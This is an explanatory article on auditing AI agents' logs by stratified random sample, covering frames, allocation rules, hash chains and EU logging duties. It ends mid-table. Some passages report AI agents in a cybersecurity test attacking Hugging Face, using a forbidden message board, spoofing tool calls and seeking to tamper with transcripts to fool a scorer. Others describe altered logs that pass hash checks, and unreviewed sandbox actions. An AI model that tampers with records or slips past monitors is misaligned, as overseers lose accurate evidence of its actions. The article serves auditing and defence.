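# Auditing AI agents by stratified random sample with a recorded seed

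## What a sampled audit of an AI agent is

In a sampled audit of an AI agent, people read a random selection of the agent's recorded actions, judge each one against written rules, and use the results to draw conclusions about the whole record. Auditors sample because agents take far more actions than anyone can read. The method is much older than AI. Survey statisticians developed it to describe populations too large to interview, factory inspectors used it to accept or reject batches of goods, and financial auditors use it to test a company's transactions. Researchers have begun to apply it to AI systems. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for example, sorts model outputs into groups by confidence and spreads a fixed number of audits over the groups, with at least one in each.

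### The agent and its log

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in practical terms as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages.

Suppose a wholesale firm uses an AI agent for office work, and a clerk asks it to settle the month's supplier invoices. The agent searches the mailbox, reads the invoices, corrects a ledger entry, writes to a supplier about a missing order number and pays the bills. Occasionally it also changes who may open a shared folder. Each of these logged steps is an *action*, meaning a step that has an effect or requests one (a search counts because it requests data from another system). A *session* is everything the agent does in one run of one task, here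 from the clerk's request to the last payment. A *violation* is an action or session that breaks a rule the firm wrote down before the review began, such as "pay no invoice above $5,000 without a manager's approval". The rule must come first because a reviewer who writes it after seeing the action can choose how many violations to find.

Whether the auditor samples actions or sessions affects what a reviewer can see. If the agent splits a $9,000 invoice into two payments of $4,500, each payment looks fine alone, and the reviewer can see the breach only in the full session. In its own study, Anthropic could not link the separate requests that customers' software sends to its models into sessions, so it judged single tool calls without seeing how they combined into longer sequences. Its sample also overrepresented work that takes many small steps, such as repeated file edits, because each step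 was another chance of selection.

In this invented example, the office agent logs 100,000 actions in one week and the firm can pay for 500 reviews. The table breaks the log down by kind of action and shows how long one person would need to read every action of each kind, at five minutes per action.

| Kind of action | Number in the week | Share of the log | Hours to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
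| Reads and searches | 70,000 | 70% | 5,833 |
| File edits | 20,000 | 20% | 1,667 |
| Outside messages | 8,000 | 8% | 667 |
| Payments | 1,900 | 1.9% | 158 |
| Permission changes | 100 | 0.1% | 8 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100% | 8,333 |

Most of the log is routine reading, and few of the actions are the kind that could do the most damage. Real traffic appears to be similarly lopsided, perhaps more so. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

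### Why auditors take a sample

At an assumed average of five minutes per action, reading the whole log would take 8,333 hours, or about four years of 40-hour weeks for one person. The firm would need about 208 full-time reviewers to keep up with one agent. Reading 500 actions would take about 42 hours, roughly one person's working week. A search may take seconds to check, while a payment may require the reviewer to go back to the contract, but reading the whole log would be impractical at any plausible average.

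Financial auditors justify sampling on the same grounds. Under *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), auditors weigh the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. If that comparison does not justify accepting some uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine all the data.

A log of 100,000 actions is small by current standards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the internal platform Anthropic uses most had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given moment in August 2026, and that the company analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from that month. Reviewing a billion decisions at five minutes each would take 83 million hours. Automated systems did nearly all of the reading. They flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further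 automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company uses agents unusually heavily.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for editing files, running code or moving money rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. They add that network security operators also faced too much data and turned to sampling, for example by logging one packet in every 1,000.

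### How the selection works

The auditor first fixes a *frame*, the complete list of items that the draw can select. Here the frame is the 100,000 logged actions, each with its own number. The *sample* is the 500 actions drawn by chance from the frame. A sample is random only if the design fixes every item's chance of selection beforehand, so opening the log at a few places and reading whatever turns up does not produce a random sample. In the simplest design, every action has the same 1 in 200 chance of selection, and each sampled action represents 200 in the log.

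That design would select half a permission change on average, so an auditor who cares about permissions first divides the frame into *strata*, groups that do not overlap and together cover the frame, and draws a minimum number from each. The five kinds of action in the table would work as strata. A computer then selects the actions using a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns one starting number, the *seed*, into a long series of numbers that behaves like a random one. The same seed, used with the same code, frame and strata, always produces the same 500 actions, so anyone who has all four can repeat the draw and confirm that the selection came from that seed.

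### Other ways of overseeing an agent

A sampled audit reviews actions the agent has already taken, so it cannot stop a bad payment. Requiring approval before an action can, because the agent halts until a person decides whether it may go on. But people stop paying attention to the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. An auditor with 500 actions to read and no project waiting can at least think about each one.

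Automated monitoring replaces the human reviewer with a *monitor*, a program (often another language model) that rates how suspicious each action or session is. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that every action of Anthropic's internal research agents passes through one monitor before it runs, and that a separate system analyses the activity afterwards. The first monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. The rate of violations could be higher or lower, because a monitor misses some violations and blocks some harmless actions. Having people read a random sample of the decisions it allowed would give some evidence of what it missed.

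In some systems, the automatic check covers only some of the agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that OpenAI built for its programming agent, Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without this review. The second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions may act inside the sandbox, where its actions are not reviewed. An audit sample drawn from all 10,000 actions would give the 9,280 unreviewed ones a chance of selection.

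Developers also test agents before release, on tasks they choose. These tests can cover dangerous situations that rarely arise in ordinary work, and nobody is harmed if the agent fails. They cannot show what the agent does for real customers with real accounts. Anthropic writes that pre-release testing alone could not have produced many of the findings in its study of agents in use.

In an investigation after an incident, investigators try to find out why a known event happened, which requires much deeper access than an audit. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour. An investigator may understand one bad payment thoroughly without knowing how many others there were. An auditor using a sample can estimate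 that, say, 1% of payments broke the approval rule, but often can't explain why any of them did.

These methods work best together. The talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* describes oversight as a combination of methods, some applied before an action, some as it is about to happen, and some to its results.

### How often, or whether at all

An auditor needs a different sample to estimate how often violations occur than to find out whether any occurred at all.

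It makes sense to ask how often a rule is broken when people and machines break it now and then and the firm can live with some failures. One example is a rule that every ledger correction must carry a note. The firm wants to know whether there are too many failures, and financial auditors set the limit in advance, calling it the "tolerable rate". The PCAOB gives 5% or less as a reasonable limit where the auditor relies heavily on the control under test, and 10% or more where other evidence is available. To estimate a rate for the whole log, the auditor must give every action a known, nonzero chance of selection. The sample should include routine actions, since they make up most of the log.

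For other rules, no rate of violations is tolerable. If the rule is "never give an outside account access to the payroll folder", the firm wants to know whether it was ever broken. It makes sense to look where a violation is most likely, because one confirmed case answers the question. A clean sample can't rule out a violation, since an equal-chance sample of 500 will miss it 199 times out of 200 if the log contains exactly one. To be sure there were none, the firm has to read every action that could have broken the rule, which takes about eight hours for the 100 permission changes. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors to examine individually the items for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling.

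An audit can mislead when the auditor designs it for one question and reports on the other. Suppose the reviewers read all 100 permission changes and the 400 most suspicious payments, and find five violations. Five in 500 is 1%, but that figure can't be used as the violation rate of the whole log, because the 98,000 reads, edits and messages had no chance of selection and the auditor picked the payments because they looked suspicious. The review may well have been the best use of the week for finding violations.

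### Sampling error and other error

Even a well-designed estimate can differ from the true value by chance, and this difference is called *sampling error*. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 actions are violations, a rate of 1%. An equal-chance sample of 500 will contain five violations on average, but in about 93 draws out of 100 it will contain between two and nine. One auditor could report 0.4% and another 1.8%, though both worked correctly on the same log. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows and disappears when the auditor reads every action. Because the selection is random, the auditor can calculate the error's likely size.

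Other errors would remain even if reviewers read the whole log. The PCAOB calls this "nonsampling risk". For example, an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books will never discover debts missing from the books. Similarly, if the agent or its operator leaves an action out of the log or alters its entry, neither a sample nor a full reading will reveal it. Reviewers can also miss violations that are in the log. If they recognise only 60% of them, the sample of 500 will yield three on average instead of five, for an estimate of 0.6% instead of 1%. Raising the sample to 5,000 would reduce the uncertainty around the 0.6% estimate but wouldn't correct it.

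Anthropic's study of tool calls shows that labeling error can remain even when sampling error is small. With nearly a million calls in an equal-chance sample, chance would typically move the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions by less than 0.02 percentage points. But Claude classified the calls, and the researchers' checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. A larger sample would not have corrected this, so the researchers treat their estimate of human involvement, 73% of tool calls, as an upper bound.

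Human reviewers also make mistakes. In a company experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which the organisers had swapped one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also busy with another task and did not know which behaviour the study measured. An auditor who reads with the rule at hand ought to do better, though the experiment did not measure how much better. The decline over a session should still concern a firm that plans to have one person read 500 actions in a week. The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision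 can make nonsampling risk negligible. For agent logs that seems optimistic unless the auditor also measures the reviewers, for instance by adding known violations to the actions they read and counting how many they catch.

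## The log from which the sample is drawn

A random sample supports conclusions only about the log it is drawn from, not about actions missing from that log. Suppose the office agent made 1,912 payments in the week but the log holds only 1,900 of them. The auditor reads all 1,900 and finds 19 that broke the approval rule, a rate of 1%. If the 12 missing payments were all in order, the true rate is 19 in 1,912, still about 1%. If all 12 broke the rule, it is 31 in 1,912, or 1.6%. The auditor can't tell from the log which rate is right. The worse case is plausible, because a fault that lets a payment skip the approval step could also keep it out of the log.

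### Building the frame

The auditor first decides what counts as one item. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, counted a single collection of programming agents' work as 45 sessions, 2,336 human-to-agent episodes, 20,577 tool executions and 102,233 raw records. A violation rate of 1% would mean about 206 bad tool executions but less than one bad session. The definition also has to cover requests that fail. In the same collection, the agents requested 3,548 file changes, and 40 of those changes never succeeded. A failed request is still an action in the sense used here, so it belongs in the frame, with a field that records the failure. A reviewer will want to know that an agent tried to give an outsider access to a payroll folder, but should not count the failed attempt as a leak.

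Next the auditor collects records from every system the agent can act through. For the office agent these are the mail server, the accounting software, the file store and the *harness*, which is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. Some viewing tools keep only recent history. Khan and K S calculate that a tool limited to replaying 2 MiB would have missed 48.1% of the transcript data in their collection.

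Several systems may record the same action, and an action with two entries has two chances of selection. The auditor therefore removes duplicates, matching them by a unique identifier such as the bank's payment reference. Matching by content is risky because two payments of $4,500 to one supplier on one day may be halves of a split invoice, and deleting one would remove the evidence of the split.

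The auditor then has to compare the cleaned list with a source that neither the agent nor its harness can write to, such as the bank's ledger for payments or a network log for outside messages. The entries have to be matched one by one in both directions, because 12 missing payments and 12 false entries could leave the totals equal. Payments that appear only at the bank go into the sampling frame if the bank's records hold enough detail to judge them. Otherwise the auditor reports them separately, and they may be the most important finding of the audit.

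When a full comparison is too much work, an auditor can measure coverage with a sample from the outside source. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes such a check. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to have. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts they had collected for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. But most of the transcripts were missing small parts, so the collection held only a little over 90% of that activity. An auditor could likewise draw 100 random payments from the bank statement and look for each one in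 the log.

Finally, the auditor freezes the list by choosing a cut-off time, copying the list to storage that the agent cannot reach, and computing its *hash*. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing one character gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The auditor later puts the hash in the draw record so that others can confirm they have the same frame. Comparing file sizes would be a poor substitute. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a provider of verification services that found 298 web pages whose hash had changed between visits, 294 of which had stayed the same length.

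A file can be incomplete even if its hash is correct. The same provider excluded 82 of its 3,413 addresses because it might have read them only in part, and 74 of those had returned exactly the maximum number of bytes its software would accept. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every record that supports a conclusion to include a statement of whether the collection finished, what population it came from, and what the collector left out and why. For the office agent, the statement might record that all the exports finished and that the frame covers Monday to Sunday but excludes 340 test actions the firm's engineers ran on Tuesday.

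The frozen list can leave out the full text of each action, because identifiers, times and kinds of action are enough for the draw. Only the reviewers need to see the full text of the selected actions, which may include sensitive data. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions.

### Actions, sessions and outcomes

An agent can break some rules even when each step it takes is permitted. Suppose the firm forbids salary data to leave the company. On Monday the office agent prepares a budget and copies salary figures from the payroll folder into a planning spreadsheet, which it has permission to do. On Thursday, in a different session, the agent gives the firm's outside accountant access to the planning folder. This is also permitted, because the accountant often works with planning files, but it lets the accountant read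 everyone's salary.

| Unit | What a reviewer could find | What a reviewer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Violations that consist of one step, such as opening the payroll folder itself to an outsider | This breach, since each step is permitted, even after reading all 100,000 actions one at a time |
| Session | The breach, if the agent had copied and shared the figures in one session | The breach as it happened, with the copying on Monday and the sharing on Thursday |
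| Outcome, here each file that outsiders can open on Sunday night | Salary figures in a file open to the accountant | Which steps led there, whether the agent or an employee took them, and any access that ended before Sunday |

Work that runs across sessions seems to be common, at least in programming. Khan and K S traced files that one session had created and another had used, and found a median gap of 8.8 days between the two. Gaps of that length would split many such sequences between weekly frames, so an auditor of the office agent could miss them even after joining all the sessions of one week. Their collection is small, and the gaps may differ in other kinds of work.

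Sessions also take a long time to read. If the 100,000 actions came from 2,000 sessions of 50 actions each, a reviewer working at the same speed could read only ten whole sessions in the time needed for 500 single actions. Reading in sequence is probably faster, since the reviewer learns the context only once. But actions within a session tend to resemble one another, so they give less information about the overall rate than the same number drawn separately.

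The sampling unit should depend on the rule being audited. A sample of actions is suitable for checking an approval limit on single payments, provided the reviewer can open the surrounding session to look for a split invoice. To check the salary rule, an auditor needs a list of outcomes, which has to come from the file store because the agent's log does not contain one. An auditor who checks both rules therefore needs two sampling frames and should report a separate result for each.

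### Who can write to the log

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log. METR found evidence of agents trying something similar in the Hugging Face incident. It reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, and at least 96 of them, about 7%, contained *spoofed* tool calls, where the transcript showed one command and the computer ran another. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, according to an automated classifier that METR thinks applied the criterion too narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other tampering with the scoring.

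In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The agents did not mention fooling people. METR could not rule out subtler spoofing, and its classifier missed some cases that the investigators found by other means.

These percentages also don't describe AI agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and most of the transcripts came from a search for those that had used the message board. Many of these agents had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat. Tampering was therefore unusually likely in the sampling frame, and the 7% can't be applied to an office agent paying invoices.

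Still, the incident is reason enough to keep the authoritative log where the agent has no permission to write. This protects entries once the logging system has received them, but it does not help if the information was false on arrival, as with a spoofed tool call. The harness, the firm that runs the agent and the company that supplies the model may still be able to write to the log, and the people responsible for each could have something to hide after a serious mistake.

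### Append-only logs and hash chains

An *append-only* log accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The storage system can enforce this through access rights, although an administrator can often lift them. A *hash chain* makes later changes visible by linking each entry to the one before. Khan and K S use this construction:

1. The logger starts from a fixed value, h₀.
2. When the first entry, e₁, arrives, the logger joins it to h₀ and computes the hash of both: h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
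3. It joins the second entry to h₁ and computes h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), and so on, so that entry number i receives hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).
4. To check the log, anyone can recompute the hashes from the start and compare them with the stored ones.

If someone changes entry 60,000 from a payment of $9,000 to one of $900, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the person replaces that hash, the next one no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log, so hiding the change requires recomputing 40,001 hashes. A computer could probably do this in less than a second, since the prototype that Khan and K S built verifies about 126,000 entries per second.

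A hash chain protects the log only if there is a copy of the latest hash that the person rewriting the log cannot alter. If the logger sends the latest hash to the auditor or a public timestamping service every hour, a rewritten chain will not match the copies sent after the altered entry was first logged. The copies also reveal when someone has deleted entries from the end of the log, which a check of the chain alone would miss because the remaining entries still fit together.

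Even with outside copies, the chain shows only that the entries have not changed since the logger hashed them. If the first entry was false when it arrived, its hash still matches. If the harness never logged 12 payments, the chain has no break where their entries should be. Numbering the entries would not reveal the omission, because the harness numbers only the entries it writes.

### Checking the harness against a second record

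Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent, and made its harness write false logs. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes it. The other thirteen keep no such log. A language model made these judgments, and a second model from another company also found that none passed.

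Logs can be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sends several together, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, but they were still requests, and a sampling frame built from these records would omit them. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

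Careful reading is a weak defence against altered records. The researchers altered 115 records in one place each, by removing, changing or adding something, and asked three language models and 20 people whether each copy had been altered. The human verdict on each copy was the majority view of three people.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
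| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records as altered. The alterations were hard to detect because the researchers had refined them until a strong model could not pick out the altered copy even with the original beside it. Cruder changes would presumably be easier to see. But auditors probably can't rely on reviewers to notice a doctored log while judging the sampled actions.

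The researchers' remedy was a second record, a ledger that the harness could not write to. One part logged all traffic between the harness and the model, and another logged every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything that appeared only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten. In the strictest test, for which the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 clean records.

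In an earlier test, the program did nearly as well, finding 109 of 115 altered records across five formats. But under the exceptions the researchers had listed in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. Most of these false alarms came from a final tool result that the harness never sends back to the model. After the researchers added further exceptions, only one false alarm remained. A firm that adopts the method will probably need time to make similar adjustments.

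The method has gaps that someone could exploit. The researchers gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert false passages that the program would miss. The program caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record, a gap the researchers then closed with a one-line repair. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before the result reached the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false result, but the log of processes still showed the failure and revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

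Whoever operates the ledger could also falsify it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the strictest test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The study covered five harnesses and 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, so it is early evidence for the method, and nobody knows how well it would work on a week of office tasks. Some of the office agent's work already has a second record, because the bank records every payment and the mail server records every message. For the 70,000 reads and searches, the firm would need access records from the file store and the other systems the agent searches.

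### Grading the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors grade a record by who could have changed it without detection.

| Grade | Kind of record | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Changes by anyone, including the agent |
| 1 | Logs under the provider's control | Changes by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed entries in a log whose hashes an outside party witnesses | False entries that the provider makes up before the log takes them in |
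| 3 | Entries from hardware that proves to outsiders which program it runs | Changes by someone who has compromised that hardware |

The evidence as a whole takes the grade of the weakest record that a conclusion depends on. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the auditor's independence from the audited organisation, and how far the auditor's AI tools share components with the audited agent. The audit's grade is the lowest of these three.

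The example is an imaginary agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any that do not match. In the first arrangement, the agent reports each month on its own work. In the second, the company's internal audit team has another agent from the same model family repeat the comparison, using the provider's logs. In the third, an outside firm repeats the comparison with a different company's model and a fixed rule program, and an outside party witnesses the log.

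If an employee of the operator later deletes a flagged invoice from the log, the first two arrangements cannot reveal it, but in the third the deletion breaks the chain of hashes. The internal audit gets an overall grade of 0, the same as the agent's report on itself, because the two agents share a model family and are likely to overlook the same things. Even a perfectly random sample of the provider's logs would not help the internal team find the deleted entry.

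Ghanem and Al-Bander call this "an analytical case, not an empirical evaluation". Using inputs they chose themselves, they calculate that the internal audit would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The case is useful for showing which weakness blocks which kind of discovery, but it provides no evidence of how often real audits fail.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk AI systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, to monitor the system after its release, and to follow its operation in use. The article does not require anyone outside the provider to write or check the log, so a system could comply and still produce evidence of grade 1.

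Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Under both articles, the period must be longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it.

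These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, are 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes Annex III systems as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and Annex I systems as those built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

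An agent that only pays invoices and answers suppliers probably belongs to neither group, while one that screens job applicants would probably belong to the first. Even for the screening agent, the six-month minimum may be too short for a sampled audit, because a firm that audits once a year could lawfully have deleted the first half of the year's logs by the time of the audit.

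## Strata and the minimum drawn from each

After freezing the frame, the auditor decides how many actions to draw from each stratum. In an equal-chance sample of 500, these numbers would vary by chance, and about 61% of such samples would contain no permission changes.

### Stratified, quota and cluster samples

The course notes *Stratified Sampling* define stratified sampling as assigning every item to exactly one stratum and drawing a separate random sample from each, with a known chance of selection for every item.

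A *quota sample* also takes a set number from each group, but a person picks the items. Suppose a reviewer told to check 50 payments opens the first 50 from Monday morning. Friday's payments could not be selected, and nobody can calculate how far the 50 are likely to differ from the other 1,850. The results table would look the same for either method, so a reader needs to know how the auditor chose the 50.

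In a *cluster sample*, the auditor draws whole groups at random, such as ten sessions out of 2,000, and reads everything in them. This works well when each session contains some of every kind of action, but badly when actions of one kind are concentrated in a few sessions. If the agent made all its permission changes in five sessions, a draw of ten sessions would miss all of those changes more than 97% of the time. Items in a stratum, unlike those in a cluster, should be as alike as possible, because the auditor reads only a few from each stratum.

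### Three ways to divide the reviews

Let N be the number of items in the frame and Nⱼ the number in stratum j. The auditor can do n reviews in total and has to choose nⱼ, the number of items to review from stratum j.

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the frame:

nⱼ = n × Nⱼ / N

For the office agent this gives 350 reads, 100 edits, 40 messages, 9.5 payments and 0.5 permission changes. After rounding, the permission changes get one review or none. But apart from rounding, the rule still gives every action the same 1 in 200 chance of selection, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that proportional allocation gives the tightest worst-case guarantee on the overall estimate when the auditor knows only the sizes of the strata.

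*Neyman allocation*, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also considers how much the results vary within each stratum:

nⱼ = n × NⱼSⱼ / Σₖ NₖSₖ

Here Sⱼ is the standard deviation in stratum j, a measure of how much its items differ, and Σₖ means the sum over all strata. When each item either is or isn't a violation, Sⱼ = √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), where pⱼ is the stratum's violation rate. Sⱼ is largest when half the items are violations and zero when all or none are. Zuev (2013), in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, gives the theorem that this division minimizes the variance of the overall estimate for a fixed total number of reviews.

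The remaining rule starts with a *minimum per stratum*, m, and spreads the other reviews in proportion. With K strata,

nⱼ = m + (n − Km) × Nⱼ / N

With a minimum of 50, the five strata use 250 reviews, and the other 250 follow the size of the strata.

| Kind of action | Number in the week | Proportional | Minimum of 50 | Chance of selection with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches | 70,000 | 350 | 225 | 1 in 311 |
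| File edits | 20,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Outside messages | 8,000 | 40 | 70 | 1 in 114 |
| Payments | 1,900 | 9.5 | 55 | 1 in 35 |
| Permission changes | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 in 2 |

A permission change is now about 156 times as likely as a read to reach a reviewer. This is acceptable because the auditor knows both probabilities and can weight the results to correct for the difference when estimating the overall rate.

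"Proportional with a minimum" can also describe the method used by the sampling script in Cursus, a software package for preparing machine-learning data. The script first allocates reviews in proportion, then raises every stratum below the minimum to the minimum, and finally removes the excess from the larger strata. On the office agent's log, it would assign 265, 86, 50, 50 and 50 reviews. The total is 501 because the script rounds each reduction down. Both methods are legitimate, but if an auditor records only the name of the rule, others can't tell whether a read had a 1 in 311 or a 1 in 264 chance of selection. The draw record should therefore list the actual number of reviews for each stratum.

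### Why Neyman allocation is hard to use for violations

Suppose violations make up 0.1% of reads, 1% of edits, 2% of messages, 5% of payments and 10% of permission changes. Neyman allocation would assign these 192, 172, 97, 36 and 3 reviews respectively. Permission changes get only three, despite having the highest violation rate, because the rule minimises the error in the estimated overall rate, and the 100 permission changes among 100,000 actions hardly affect that rate.

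The auditor would also need to know these rates before the audit, and small errors in them can change the sample sizes considerably. When violations are rare, Sⱼ is close to the square root of the violation rate, so it changes quickly near zero. Few firms could say in advance whether the rate for reads is closer to 0.1% or 0.4%, but guessing 0.4% instead of 0.1% would raise the number of reads sampled from 192 to 277.

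A common remedy is to estimate the standard deviations from a small first sample, called a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses a pilot of ten items per stratum. But if 1% of a stratum's items are violations, a pilot of that size will contain none about 90% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and Neyman allocation assigns the stratum no further reviews.

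*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) studies the same failure in experiments where researchers use a pilot to set the sizes of the treatment and control groups. If an outcome occurs with probability q, the chance that M pilot observations are all the same is qᴹ + (1 − q)ᴹ. For reads with a violation rate of 0.1%, a pilot of 100 would show no variation about 90% of the time. In Yamin's simulations, based on four field experiments, the average loss of precision from Neyman allocation with a pilot of 30 people was infinite in six of nine cases, because it sometimes left a group with no observations. In the stratified design the loss reached 72%, while an allocation that ignored the pilot lost at most 5.59%.

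Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can do worse than an equal split, even as the main sample grows without limit. One cause is high *kurtosis*, which means that a few extreme values account for most of the variation. Rare violations fit that description. A yes-or-no result that occurs 1% of the time has a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

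*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* avoids estimates of zero by adding half an error and half a correct answer to each pilot. A clean pilot of ten then gives an estimated error rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. This probably helps little with violations. If all five pilots are clean, all five strata get the same standard deviation, and the rule becomes proportional allocation again. If one pilot contains a single violation, that stratum's estimated standard deviation is about 65% higher than the others'. In a stratum with a 1% violation rate, a pilot of ten would contain a single violation by luck 9% of the time.

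The gain from Neyman allocation may also be small. The same study simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, divided into strata by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviews, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation, even though Neyman allocation used the true standard deviations. However, about 20% of the answers were wrong, and the difference can be larger when errors are concentrated in small strata.

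A minimum per stratum guarantees that some of every stratum is read, whatever the pilot suggests. Yamin considers a fixed minimum a crude fix for Neyman allocation, because a high minimum keeps the design far from the best one even after the pilot has shown which design is best, while a low minimum protects little. An auditor who wants to report on each stratum separately has a reason to set a minimum regardless of the pilot.

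### What the minimum costs

The minimum reduces the number of reads in the sample from 350 to 225, which multiplies the typical sampling error in their violation rate by √(350/225), an increase of about 25%. The effect on the error in the overall rate depends on which strata contain the violations. The table shows the *standard error*, the typical size of the sampling error, for three invented situations. Its proportional sample has nine payments and one permission change.

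| Where the violations are | Proportional | Minimum of 50 | Neyman, if the auditor knew the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 535 violations, from 0.1% of reads up to 10% of permission changes | 0.32 points | 0.29 points | 0.26 points |
| 1,000 violations, 1% of every kind of action | 0.44 points | 0.51 points | 0.44 points |
| 700 violations, all of them reads | 0.37 points | 0.46 points | 0.31 points |

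In the first situation, the minimum makes the overall estimate more precise because it moves reviews to strata whose results vary more. In the last, it moves reviews away from the only stratum that matters, and the auditor would need about 680 reviews instead of 500 to match the precision of the proportional sample. Nobody knows before the audit which situation applies, but if the firm suspects that the agent often reads files it shouldn't, a large minimum for the other four strata is a poor choice.

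The minimum reduces accuracy most when it uses up the whole budget and every stratum gets the same number of draws. In the GPT-5.5 simulation, drawing equal numbers raised the typical error from 2.46 to 4.56 percentage points, because most answers belonged to a few large strata.

### Choosing the minimum

The auditor can set the minimum sample for a stratum by working backwards from what the audit should establish about it. These figures are for a large stratum, with reviewers who recognise every violation.

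| What the auditor wants to be able to say | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
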